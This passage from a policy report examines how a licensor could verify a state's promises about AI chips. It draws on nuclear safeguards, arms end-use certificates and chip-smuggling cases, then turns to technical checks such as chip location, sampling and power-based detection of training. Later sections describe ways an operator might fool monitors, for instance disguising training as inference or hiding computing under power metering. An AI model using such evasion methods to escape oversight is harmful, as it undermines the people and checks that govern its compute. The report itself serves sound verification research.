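The United States adds its own conditions through "123 agreements", named after a section of its Atomic Energy Act. American companies generally cannot export a reactor or its fuel to a country without such an agreement and an export licence from regulators. The partner country promises not to use what it receives for any military purpose. It also needs American consent to pass the material on, enrich it, or reprocess it (separate plutonium from spent fuel). If it explodes a nuclear device, or ends or seriously breaks its safeguards agreement, the United States can demand the return of the equipment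 and material it supplied, and of any material made with them.

These agreements are as close as any existing arrangement to a licence held by a state. The government makes the promises, an international body inspects, and the agreement gives the supplier a remedy. Taking back a used reactor is hardly practical, because it is huge and radioactive, but the right of return gives the supplier a legal claim to the fuel and a strong bargaining position.

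The United Arab Emirates accepted even stricter terms in its 2009 agreement, giving up uranium enrichment and fuel reprocessing on its territory. It also brought an Additional Protocol into force. The July 2026 rule that opened AI chip exports to its ministries includes no comparable inspections and no stated right to demand the chips back. It also covers the armed forces, which the nuclear agreement excludes.

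### North Korea leaves the treaty

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992. It declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in one operation in 1990. IAEA chemists dated the work from the radioactive decay in samples of plutonium and waste. Their results suggested several operations over a longer period, so North Korea might have had more plutonium than it admitted. The IAEA asked for a special inspection of two sites suspected of holding the waste, and showed American satellite pictures of them to its Board.

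North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would withdraw from the NPT, which allows a state to leave with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. In April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council, which called on it to comply but imposed no sanctions. After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. Under a 1994 deal it froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of new reactors.

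That deal collapsed in 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of a secret enrichment effort. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and left the treaty the next month, claiming that only one day remained of the notice period it had begun in 1993. It tested a bomb in October 2006. Inspectors returned in 2007 to watch another freeze, but North Korea expelled them in April 2009 and they have not been back.

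The IAEA now monitors North Korea from a distance. In September 2026, the *EU Statement on Agenda item 6* (2026) cited the agency's findings that North Korea had expanded enrichment at Kangson and opened another enrichment facility at Yongbyon.

The inspectors' chemical analysis worked within months of their arrival, but no one could make North Korea act on the result. A comprehensive safeguards agreement normally lasts only as long as the state belongs to the NPT, so North Korea's withdrawal from the treaty also ended the inspections. Licensors could write an AI licence whose duties continue after the agreement ends for any chips already supplied, as those in American nuclear agreements do for nuclear material.

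### Iran and the missing uranium

Opponents of Iran's government revealed in 2002 that it was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran argued that it didn't have to report the plant yet, because the older reporting rule let it wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. But inspectors also found undeclared nuclear material and experiments, and the Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006. The Council ordered Iran to stop enrichment and imposed sanctions.

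A 2015 agreement restricted Iran's enrichment and opened its facilities to closer inspection, including under the Additional Protocol. The United States left the agreement in 2018. In February 2021, Iran stopped applying the protocol and the rule requiring early notice of new facilities. Inspectors kept visiting its declared plants but could no longer see where Iran made centrifuges.

Meanwhile the IAEA was investigating uranium traces at sites Iran had never declared. Its head, Rafael Grossi, told the Board in June 2025 that the sites had been part of a structured nuclear programme until the early 2000s. On 12 June the Board found Iran in non-compliance. The same day, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iran that morning, and the United States struck three nuclear sites there on 22 June.

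The IAEA estimated that on 13 June Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms and worked out the rest from operating records. At 60 per cent, the stock would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Grossi has said that it could be enough for up to ten bombs if Iran chose to build them, but that this does not mean Iran has a bomb.

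Some inspections resumed between August and November 2025, when inspectors visited the Bushehr power station and undamaged facilities in Tehran, but no site that the bombing had damaged. In September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo on how to restore access. Iran ended it on 20 November, the day the Board passed another resolution demanding compliance. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and the IAEA stopped its visits until June, when it returned to Bushehr.

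The IAEA could still monitor Iran by satellite. In February, images showed regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, but they could not show what the vehicles were carrying.

On 9 September 2026 the Board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Twenty-three members voted in favour, Russia, China and Niger voted against, eight abstained, and one could not vote because it had not paid its dues (ABC News, *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council*, 2026). Russia and China can veto any new sanctions. They said in a joint statement with Iran that the referral had no legal basis (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026).

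Najafi (2026), Iran's ambassador, argued in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* that war had made inspections impossible, and that the Vienna Convention allows a state to suspend a treaty duty when performance becomes impossible or circumstances change fundamentally. He pointed out that the IAEA had withdrawn its own inspectors for safety reasons. The argument has force for a tunnel under threat of bombardment, but much less for undamaged laboratories and very little for the written report that Iran still owes on where its uranium is. The IAEA maintains that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

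Najafi also objected that the IAEA had never reported the diversion of even one gram. Under the safeguards agreement, the Board can act without such a report if the IAEA "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion", as the Board found in June 2025. The state being inspected therefore bears the consequences of its secrecy. A licence for AI would need a similar clause, or State A could avoid a finding of breach by keeping inspectors out.

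In November the IAEA told its members that it still did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was or whether it held nuclear material (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). The only inspections of the previous quarter had been at Bushehr (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not go ahead under American threats, but reaffirmed its commitment to resume its obligations when conditions allowed (AP, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). Iranian lawmakers were debating withdrawal from the NPT (Euronews, *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT*, 2026).

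### The military exception

The NPT bans nuclear explosives but not every military use of nuclear energy. For example, a state may use uranium to power a submarine. Paragraph 14 of the standard safeguards agreement therefore allows a government to take material out of inspection for a non-explosive military purpose.

Before a state exempts nuclear material from safeguards for a military activity, it must tell the IAEA and make clear that it will not use the material for weapons. The state and the IAEA then agree on how long the exemption will last and what the state will report. The IAEA must know the total quantity and composition of the exempt material, and inspections resume when the material returns to peaceful use. But the IAEA has no right to approve the military activity or to learn secret information about it.

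No state has yet used the paragraph, but Australia and Brazil are discussing arrangements with the IAEA. Australia plans to buy nuclear-powered submarines under its AUKUS pact with the United States and Britain, and Brazil is developing its own. Australia's submarines would hold highly enriched uranium in sealed reactors. Supporters argue that a sealed unit is hard to open and easy to account for when it is returned. Critics fear that another state could cite the precedent, move tonnes of uranium into military facilities and divert some of it there.

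Naval reactors are a rare exception in nuclear energy, but a similar exception for AI could cover much of what a government does. If State A could exempt its defence ministry's computing on the same terms, inspectors would learn how many chips the ministry had but not what it used them for.

### What carries over to AI

Chips fit the nuclear model best. They stay whole, whereas plutonium in a reprocessing plant can turn into liquid or dust, so an inspector's count of chips should match the records exactly. Inspectors can test a sample instead of every chip. If State A had secretly replaced 1 per cent of its 100,000 chips with dummies, an inspector who tested 300 at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one dummy.

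A significant quantity is much harder to set for chips, because the computing needed to train a model of a given ability keeps falling as methods improve, while the amount of plutonium in a bomb depends on physics. A licensor could start from the threshold that Trager and colleagues suggested for licensing a model, 10²⁴ operations. An H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40 per cent of that speed, 1,000 of them would reach the threshold in about a month, so the 1 per cent that State A had hidden would already matter.

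Detection time is a bigger problem. Working together, the 100,000 chips would pass the threshold in about seven hours. In about a month they would reach 10²⁶ operations, the level at which the 2025 US framework restricted model weights. Monthly visits would be too late to catch the smaller run and might only just catch the larger one. Inspectors would need a continuous record of the chips' work, like the one cameras provide for spent fuel.

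Material accounting cannot detect the copying of model weights. The IAEA can detect missing uranium because uranium that has been moved is no longer in the store. If an official in State A copied a model's weights onto a portable drive, the original file would still be there and the inventory would show nothing missing. A right of return would also mean little, because State A could hand back the weights and keep a copy. Seals and access records could make copying harder or show who had opened the file.

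Civil and military AI work also run on the same machines. Nuclear inspectors have a somewhat similar difficulty, because one enrichment plant can make fuel for power stations or material for bombs, but they can measure how enriched the product is. They also don't have to track how a reactor's electricity is used, and a safeguarded reactor may legally power an arms factory. A civilian-only AI licence would require much more of its inspectors, who would have to judge what State A did with each model's output. A licence that limited only the size of training runs would be closer to what the IAEA does.

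Most of what State A declares would be inference, which leaves no physical residue. The IAEA found traces of uranium at Iranian sites well over a decade after the work there had ended, but a chip used to plan an air strike is physically the same afterwards as one used to read X-rays. Power consumption might show that the machines were busy, but not who was using them. The best evidence would be computer records, which State A would hold if it owned the data centre. Under hosted access, the provider would hold them, giving it a view of the licensee's activity that nuclear inspectors rarely get.

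State A might also hesitate to declare its sites. Iran was attacked while under inspection, and it has complained about the confidentiality of the information it gives the IAEA. A list of data centres, with their locations and the ministries that use them, would help an enemy plan an attack. A licensor could offer to keep the list secret or limit who sees it, but then State A and the licensor would each be relying on the other's promise.

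## What is a government's written end-use promise worth?

Few inspectorates have the IAEA's legal powers. When a government buys rifles, missile parts or advanced machine tools abroad, the supplier usually relies first on an end-user certificate, a signed promise about who will use the goods, where and for what purpose. Arms exporters have used these certificates for decades, with many failures. State A would probably have to sign something similar for its chips.

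### What the buyer promises

The buyer first names the user. Naming only "the government" is too broad, because an army could then pass the goods to the secret police without breaking the promise. Germany addresses this for small arms by requiring buyers outside the EU, NATO and a few close partners to promise not to hand the weapons to another user in their own country without German consent, according to a government report to the Bundestag, the German parliament.

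A stated purpose such as "national defence" or "peaceful purposes" excludes very little. *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, describes a partner country suspected of using an American aircraft for unauthorised purposes. The State Department found no violation because the sale agreement had not clearly limited how the country could use the aircraft.

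The certificate also specifies a location, at least the destination country and sometimes a particular base. Another government in GAO's audit moved American fighter jets to bases the United States had not approved and flew them from there.

The buyer then agrees not to re-export the goods without the supplier's consent. Unless the clause has a time limit, the supplier keeps this veto for as long as the goods exist.

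Finally, the buyer may accept inspections after delivery, known as post-shipment checks. If it doesn't, the supplier depends on others to notice a breach. US officials learned of 12 of the possible violations in GAO's audit from news reports or social media.

Some end-use certificates are forged. Around 2000, arms dealers used fake papers in Guinea's name to buy weapons for Liberia. A supplier can usually expose a forgery by asking the government that supposedly signed it. A false promise that a government really did sign is harder to detect. In 1999 Burkina Faso's defence ministry certified that 68 tonnes of Ukrainian arms were for its own forces, but UN investigators later found that the cargo had gone on to Liberia. If State A's government lied, the licensor would have no higher authority in the country to ask.

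### Chemicals for countries outside the treaty

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, relies on end-use certificates for some chemical exports to countries that have not joined. Members accept international inspections, but inspectors have no right to enter factories in the few non-member countries, which include Egypt, Israel and North Korea.

Members may not sell these countries nerve agents or the chemicals that come closest to them. They may sell some common industrial chemicals that could also help make weapons, such as phosgene, an ingredient of many plastics. For these, the exporting government must obtain a certificate from the buyer's government. The certificate must state that the chemicals will serve only purposes the Convention allows and will not be transferred again. It must also list their types and quantities, their end uses, and the users' names and addresses.

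The certificate does not have to include a right of inspection, so the exporter has little way of knowing how the chemicals are used after delivery. The treaty's members accepted that risk for chemicals that industry uses in bulk, and banned sales of the more dangerous ones. A licensor of AI could likewise match its demands to the risk. It might accept a certificate alone for a few dozen chips, but require much more for State A's 100,000.

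### India's peaceful explosion

Canada agreed in 1956 to supply India with a research reactor, later known as CIRUS, and the United States provided heavy water to run it. India promised to use the reactor and its products for peaceful purposes only. The agreement gave Canada no right to inspect.

In 1971 Canadian Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau warned Indian Prime Minister Indira Gandhi that Canada would reconsider its help if India used Canadian supplies in a nuclear explosive. Gandhi replied that neither side could change the agreement alone and that she saw no need to interpret it for a hypothetical case.

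On 18 May 1974 India exploded a device containing plutonium from the reactor and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. The claim was more plausible then than it sounds now, because the United States had spent years studying nuclear blasts as a way to dig harbours and release natural gas, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which India had not joined, provided for sharing the benefits of peaceful explosions. But a device built for those purposes could also be used to destroy a city. Raja Ramanna, one of the scientists who led the Indian project, acknowledged in 1997 that the device had been a bomb.

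Canada suspended nuclear cooperation and ended it in 1976, but India kept running the reactor until 2010. Later nuclear agreements banned any explosive device, whatever its purpose, so suppliers no longer had to argue about motives. A promise by State A to use AI only for "defensive" work would invite the same argument that India's promise did, since software that finds weaknesses in State A's own networks can also find them in other people's.

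### Swiss grenades in Syria

In 2012 a Swiss newspaper published a photograph of a Swiss-made hand grenade in Syria. Investigators found that it was one of about 225,000 that the UAE had bought in 2003 and 2004. The UAE had promised not to re-export them, but it gave some to Jordan, and from there they reached Syria. In 2005 Switzerland had discovered that the UAE had also passed 40 Swiss howitzers to Morocco.

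The problem this time was that Switzerland had no right to inspect, rather than how the promise was worded. Grenades are hard to audit anyway, because an army can say it used the missing ones in training. The UAE also lost little, because Switzerland lifted its freeze on approving arms exports to the country within months.

The affair changed Swiss practice more than Emirati practice. Since November 2012, Switzerland has been able to make an export licence conditional on the right to visit. By the end of 2024, SECO, the Swiss economic affairs secretariat, had carried out 65 such checks in 40 states, including visits to Bangladesh, Serbia and India that year.

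### What inspectors find

Germany has made post-shipment checks since 2017. In 2025 its officials visited government users of small arms in Indonesia, India, Singapore and Brazil. Like the Swiss, they check whether the buyer still has the weapons. Kriener (2025) argues that Germany should also examine how recipients use its weapons and whether that use complies with international law.

The United States checks far more often, through three programmes. Under Blue Lantern, the State Department checks arms that American companies sell abroad. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, reports that officials began more than 390 checks in 82 countries in the 2025 fiscal year and closed more than 350, of which 27 per cent were unfavourable. Officials concentrate on buyers who look risky, so the rate for all arms sales is probably lower. The most common problem was refusal to cooperate, which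 rose to 55 cases from 32 the year before. In nine cases officials could not confirm that the foreign company existed.

Golden Sentry, run by the Defense Department, covers arms that the US government supplies directly, so the promise normally comes from another government. Staff in each country must make at least one routine check every quarter, usually while on other business. For sensitive items, such as some missiles and night-vision devices, they take inventory by serial number and review storage security once a year.

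By February 2025 the Defense Department's tracker listed 158 possible violations. The State Department, which decides whether a partner has broken its promise, had reported three to Congress since 2019. Many of the others may have been minor or innocent, but GAO found that the State Department could not show it had assessed most of them. One official did not remember a case, open since 2020, in which an American military vehicle had allegedly reached a terrorist organisation.

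GAO had also found in 2022 that Golden Sentry's checks were not designed to detect use for a forbidden purpose. An officer who counts the missiles in a bunker can tell whether any are missing, but not what the army fired at.

War makes it difficult even to keep track of supplied weapons. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that inventories were overdue in June 2023 for 59 per cent, by value, of the closely monitored American weapons in Ukraine. In Israel, according to Defense News (2025), the Pentagon had records for 44 per cent of such items in November 2024, down from 69 per cent before the war in Gaza. A government at war may also have the strongest reasons to break its end-use promises.

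The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the programme most relevant to AI chips. Its *Annual Report to Congress* reports 1,840 checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, nearly all of them after shipment. An officer visits the user and recommends a rating of favourable, unfavourable or unverified. "Unverified" means the officer could not complete the check, perhaps because the user would not cooperate or the goods could not be traced.

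The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) covers 676 checks from the 2022 and 2023 fiscal years that mainly concerned diversion to Russia or Belarus. BIS rated 544 favourable, 38 unfavourable and 94 unverified, so its officers could not reach a finding more than twice as often as they found a breach.

These checks cover a tiny share of exports. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counted 642 post-shipment checks in China and Hong Kong over five years, or about one for every 14,600 of the 9.3 million exports. Ninety-nine of the 642 were still open, and 23 of those had never taken place. BIS managers learned of this only from the auditors. Some checks elsewhere involve a conflict of interest. GAO found that BIS borrows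 staff whose job is to promote American exports, so the same official could help a firearms distributor find business and later inspect it.

### What happens when a government blocks a check

A refused check usually leaves the supplier with suspicion but no proof, so a good certificate has to specify what happens next. BIS adopted a timetable for this in 2022. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, if a host government's inaction prevents a check for 60 days, BIS puts the company due to be checked on its Unverified List, which means extra paperwork for anyone exporting to it. If the government keeps obstructing, a further 60-day process can move the company to the Entity List, a trade blacklist.

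Checks in China and Hong Kong rose from 62 in fiscal year 2022 to 238 in fiscal year 2023, which began just before the timetable came into use. The threat probably helped, but China also lifted its pandemic travel restrictions that year.

Under this timetable, a company is punished for its government's obstruction. This may work when the company has influence with officials, but if the user is State A's defence ministry, there is no company to punish. Companies also obstruct checks themselves. In a Federal Register (2025) notice, the US government blacklisted an Indian firm, AR Sales, for diverting goods to Russia or trying to, and for evasive behaviour that prevented checks or made them inaccurate.

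Under German rules, if a government breaks its end-use promise or refuses a visit it had agreed to, Germany generally stops supplying it with weapons of war until it corrects the problem.

In February 2025, Jordan refused to let Swiss inspectors see certain weapons, and the inspectors found "no trace" of some others, according to Swissinfo's *Jordan rebuffs Swiss arms control inspectors*. The inspectors could not establish whether Jordan had lost the untraced weapons, given them away or stored them elsewhere. But Switzerland did learn from the visit how seriously Jordan took its promise, which it could not have learned from the end-use certificate.

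### Germany keeps its promise

In 2022 Germany gave Ukraine Gepard anti-aircraft tanks and wanted to send about 12,400 rounds of Swiss-made ammunition for them. It had promised not to re-export the ammunition without Swiss consent, so it asked, and Switzerland refused twice. *Sicherheit als Standortfaktor* (2026), a paper by the Swiss business federation economiesuisse, explains that Swiss law did not allow re-export to a country in an international armed conflict. Switzerland turned down other European governments for the same reason.

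Germany kept its promise, even though it thought the refusal was wrong and no Swiss inspector was counting the rounds. It wanted to stay a trusted customer of many arms suppliers, and a transfer would have been hard to hide in a country with a free press. It could also get ammunition elsewhere by paying the German company Rheinmetall to set up a new production line, which began delivering in 2023.

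The clause also hurt Switzerland. According to Swissinfo's *Swiss Arms Exports Jump as European Defense Spending Booms*, foreign buyers shunned Swiss arms for two years because of the blocked re-exports, and some manufacturers moved production abroad to get around the rules. Sales recovered in 2025, rising 43 per cent to 948 million francs.

Parliament then loosened the law, and 54.3 per cent of voters approved the change on 29 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Swiss voters agree to ease war materiel export rules* (2026). Under the new Article 18 of the Swiss Federal Assembly's *Bundesgesetz über das Kriegsmaterial* (2026), when foreign policy, neutrality or security requires it, the government may demand that buyers promise not to re-export. Buyers no longer have to make this promise in every case, and without it Switzerland would have no right to inspect.

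The change does not allow direct sales to Ukraine. Direct deliveries to countries at war remain illegal unless the country is one of 36 listed partners (Keaten 2026, *Swiss voters approve easing arms export rules for Western partners*). According to the Swiss foreign ministry (EDA) in *Faktenblatt Neutralität und Ausfuhr von Kriegsmaterial*, duties under the law of neutrality also continue even if voters change the national rules.

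Switzerland could not enforce its veto strictly without losing customers, who could buy elsewhere. The United States can be stricter with AI chips, at least while few other suppliers can match its products.

### AI chips sold through third countries

Chip smugglers often lie about the end user. A company in a country allowed to buy the chips tells the supplier they are for its own use, then sends them to China. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud in a case involving servers worth about $390 million. Prosecutors alleged that the men had lied to the suppliers about who would end up with the servers, which went on to Malaysia.

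Later cases have been larger. In December 2025 US prosecutors announced that a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty over a scheme to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. In March 2026 they charged three people, including a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to divert $2.5 billion of servers to China through front companies in Southeast Asia. BIS calls it the largest semiconductor smuggling case ever, though the charges have not been proven. The servers were worth at least half as much as State A's planned cluster.

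Nobody knows how many chips are smuggled into China. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand there during 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That wide range shows how little anyone can learn from the paperwork. Much larger sales are also under suspicion. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that some of the chips from $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and a company called Megaspeed may have gone to China.

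Companies, not governments, made the false statements in these prosecutions. A government's promise could still have helped, because only local authorities can raid a warehouse or arrest a dealer. Singapore prosecuted, and in July 2025 Malaysia began requiring permits to export advanced American AI chips. The United States nevertheless included both countries in its November 2026 restrictions.

### What makes a promise credible

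India's promise failed because nobody had defined "peaceful" narrowly enough. The grenades case suggests that a narrow definition is not enough if the supplier can't count the goods or enter the place where they should be. End-use promises suit chips better than grenades, because chips have serial numbers and are not used up in military training.

A right of entry is only useful if refusing entry brings a penalty. Otherwise a government that has broken its promise will keep inspectors out and accept the suspicion. The German rule handles this well by treating a refusal as seriously as a breach. Under such a rule, State A could not gain by hiding the evidence.

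The government must also stand to lose more than it would gain by cheating, and the licensor must be willing to impose that loss. American practice is mixed. After one partner made an unauthorised transfer, the State Department paused that partner's security assistance and moved millions of dollars elsewhere. But GAO also found that officials had agreed to sell at least $46 billion of arms to 12 other partners before resolving their suspected violations. Stopping every sale on suspicion would punish innocent governments, but a partner that receives new weapons during an investigation has little reason to fear its outcome.

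Embassies can also be reluctant to report problems. A Defense Department official told GAO that staff might not report badly stored night-vision devices because they feared damaging relations with the host country. A licensor that needs State A as an ally would also be tempted to overlook violations.

### A certificate for State A

A certificate covering State A's data centre and its hosted model might contain the following clauses, in plain words.

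| Subject | What State A would promise | What could reveal a breach |
|---|---|---|
| User | Only the health ministry, the tax authority and the defence ministry's pay office will use the system. Contractors need your consent. | Records of who logs in |
| Purpose | We will read medical scans, process tax returns and pay soldiers. We will not choose targets, plan attacks or track people for their opinions. | Records of what the system did |
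| Training | We will not train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations without your consent. | A continuous record of the chips' work |
| Place | The chips listed by serial number will stay at this address. | A visit and a count |
| Transfer | We will not sell, lend or move the chips, or rent out their computing power. | A count for missing chips, customer records for renting |
| Weights | We will not copy any model weights you supply. | Access records, if nobody has altered them |
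| Entry | Your inspectors may enter any room that holds the chips within 48 hours. You may treat a refusal as a breach. | An unannounced visit |
| Consequences | After a breach you may stop deliveries and close the guilty ministry's accounts. Hospitals will keep their access. Our duties last as long as we hold the chips. | The licensor's own response to a breach |

The certificate alone would let the licensor confirm only that the right official had signed it and that the serial numbers matched the supplier's records. A visit would show whether the chips were where State A had promised to keep them and whether any were missing. State A could break its promises about purpose, training, renting or model weights without moving a chip, so checking those promises would require computer records, most of which State A would hold.

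The purpose clause would also need regular revision. If the tax authority wanted to use the system to detect fraud, it would have to ask first, and a long list of permitted uses would produce many such requests. A looser clause would save time but leave more room for the argument that India made. The certificate could therefore ban a few uses, allow routine ones and require consent for the rest.

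State A should ask for a promise in return. The licensor could promise to answer urgent requests within, say, 72 hours and to explain any refusal. Germany needed a quick answer about ammunition for a country under attack, and State A might need one during an epidemic or a cyberattack.

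## Could outsiders check how a state uses AI?

A licensor checking the promises in State A's certificate for itself would have to find out where the chips are, how much computing they did, whether the computing was training or inference, and what the inference was for. Each is harder to establish than the one before.

Two reports describe most of the available methods. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, considered how governments could check each other's promises when the likely cheat is another well-funded government. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, proposed six largely independent "layers" of checking. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three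 rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies.

Governments could start using the people-based layers soon. But Scher and Thiergart thought most of the methods in their report needed years of research, and Baker and colleagues expected a determined state could get around the technical layers until engineers made much more progress. Both reports also focus on very large projects. Baker and colleagues cover the use of thousands of chips for months, which fits a training run better than an army asking a finished model a few thousand questions a day.

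### Where are the chips?

Suppliers could register the serial number and location of every AI chip. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect this to work for new chips, because few companies make them or the memory and machinery they depend on. Older chips would be harder to register. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that owned them, but the large facilities it catalogued held only 15 per cent of the total.

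Inspectors can check a register by visiting the buildings, counting the chips and installing cameras. Scher and Thiergart point out that governments could start doing this now if the host state lets the inspectors in.

Outsiders could also check roughly where a chip is. A server at a known address sends the chip a message and times how long it takes to get back a reply that only the chip's secret key can produce. A signal covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a round trip of ten milliseconds puts the chip within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. Several servers in different countries can narrow the area, though rarely to a single building. The method fails if someone extracts the key, so Scher and Thiergart want better-protected chips first. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that engineers have already demonstrated the method on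 Nvidia's H100.

The US Congress may require something like this for exported chips. A House committee approved the Chip Security Act in March 2026, a week after prosecutors announced the Super Micro charges (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). The bill would let the Commerce Department choose among methods including location signals, company attestations and on-site audits. Rehman objects that the committee's text calls only for "periodic" audits, and argues that audits should be random or come at very short notice (*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026).

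The semiconductor industry's trade body called the tracking requirement "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). In mid-November lawmakers were still negotiating whether to include the bill in the annual defence act.

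None of these methods finds undeclared data centres, but satellites can find the largest ones. Koopmanschap and Barten put the lower limit for detection at about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s, because a site of that size needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. In one test, a program searching satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 chips has cooling units like those of a hospital or supermarket. State A's planned data centre would be obvious from space, but a separate building with 1,000 of its chips probably would not.

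Electricity records can reveal much smaller sites. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that 16 H100s and their cooling draw about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American households. Utilities have already found loads of that size. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s. The power company compared the electricity entering each part of its network with the amount its meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80 per cent.

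Small clusters that share a meter with a large business are harder to spot, so inspectors would have to visit likely buildings. Parshall estimates that in many scenarios the United States would need about 30,000 visits a year, similar to the number its workplace safety inspectors make. The estimate leaves out sites that generate their own power. The method also suits a government looking for private violators, but if outsiders suspect State A's government itself, the state's own power company probably holds the data they need.

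### Checking 300 chips out of 100,000

Counting is much easier at a declared site. A random check of 300 chips would probably reveal that 1,000 of State A's 100,000 were missing, just as it would reveal dummies. Each chip that an inspector picks from the supplier's list has a 99 per cent chance of being there. The chance that all 300 are there is 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, or about 5 per cent. So the chance of finding at least one gap is

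1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

Smaller thefts take much more work to detect. To have the same 95 per cent chance, the inspector would have to check about 3,000 chips if 100 were missing and about 26,000 if 10 were missing.

The sample has to be spread randomly across servers. AI chips commonly sit eight to a server, so an inspector might save time by checking every chip in 38 servers. If State A had removed 125 whole servers, checking those 304 chips would reveal a gap only about 32 per cent of the time. Checking one chip in each of 300 servers brings the chance back to 95 per cent. The inspector should also choose the serial numbers on arrival and test that each chip works, since a dummy can carry a real serial number.

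Some chips in a cluster of this size will always be broken or away for repair, so a gap does not prove diversion. The licence should require State A to log each removal before the inspectors arrive.

Even if the army had used the whole data centre every night to choose targets, the inspectors could still check all 100,000 chips and find every one.

### How much computing did they do?

Computing can be accounted for in much the same way as nuclear material. Under Scher and Thiergart's "compute accounting" scheme, the operator logs what its chips did, inspectors check whether the log is accurate, and the operator shows that too few chip-hours remain unaccounted for to complete a forbidden project. State A's chips would supply 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. A training run of 10²⁴ operations, the limit in State A's certificate, would need only about 700,000 chip-hours, or 1 per cent,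 so the log would have to account accurately for more than 99 per cent of the total to rule one out.

Inspectors can test the log by re-running a sample of its jobs. They take the model, data and code for each job, run it on their own machines, and compare the results. If 1 per cent of the logged chip-hours are false and the inspectors choose 300 jobs in proportion to their size, they have about a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one false job. The comparison is complicated by the fact that a model can give slightly different answers to the same request. A larger obstacle is that State A would have to hand over its models and data, so the work would have to take place in a data centre that both sides trusted, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

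Re-running logged jobs shows whether they took place, but it cannot detect a job that the operator left out of the log. To detect omitted jobs, inspectors need an independent measure of how much computing the machines did, and electricity use is the obvious candidate. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested this measure on Nvidia's A100 chips in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* The energy a chip spends on each operation varies greatly with the type of work, so one meter reading can fit many different amounts of computing. In the worst case, an operator monitored only by meter could hide computing equal to 116 per cent of the machine's declared capacity. When inspectors could also re-run the declared work and the operator accepted further restrictions, the figure fell to about 6 per cent.

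At the rated speed of 100,000 H100s, six per cent of State A's data centre could perform 10²⁴ operations in about two days and 10²⁶ in a little over six months. If the A100 result held for a cluster of that size, which nobody has shown, inspectors could use the method to enforce the higher limit over a few months, but not the lower one.

Baker and colleagues also suggest devices that intercept the data passing between chips, so inspectors can look for traffic that the declared jobs don't explain. Engineers could fit some versions to existing machines, but the strongest would require new hardware.

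### Was it training or inference?

During a large training run, the chips calculate together, then use less power while they exchange results, and repeat this cycle about once a second. Inference has no such regular cycle, because requests arrive and finish at different times.

A power meter for the whole building might be enough to detect the power cycle of AI training. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a data centre and detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from only two meter readings a second, with false alarms in 1 per cent of cases. The most effective disguise they tried worked fairly well for a few minutes at a time, but a full day of readings was still enough to detect at least 87 per cent of the disguised runs. In small-scale tests, training with the disguise also needed about twice as much computing,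 or more. However, all the power data came from a model, and other equipment with a similar cycle could cause false alarms.

Sensors closer to the chips give a clearer signal. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the signal in five-second stretches while the chip ran 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models that were new to it. They also disguised training as inference in four ways, which slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. The software caught three of the disguises at least 99 per cent of the time. It caught the fourth 48 to 88 per cent of the time, depending on the model, until the researchers added a special rule.

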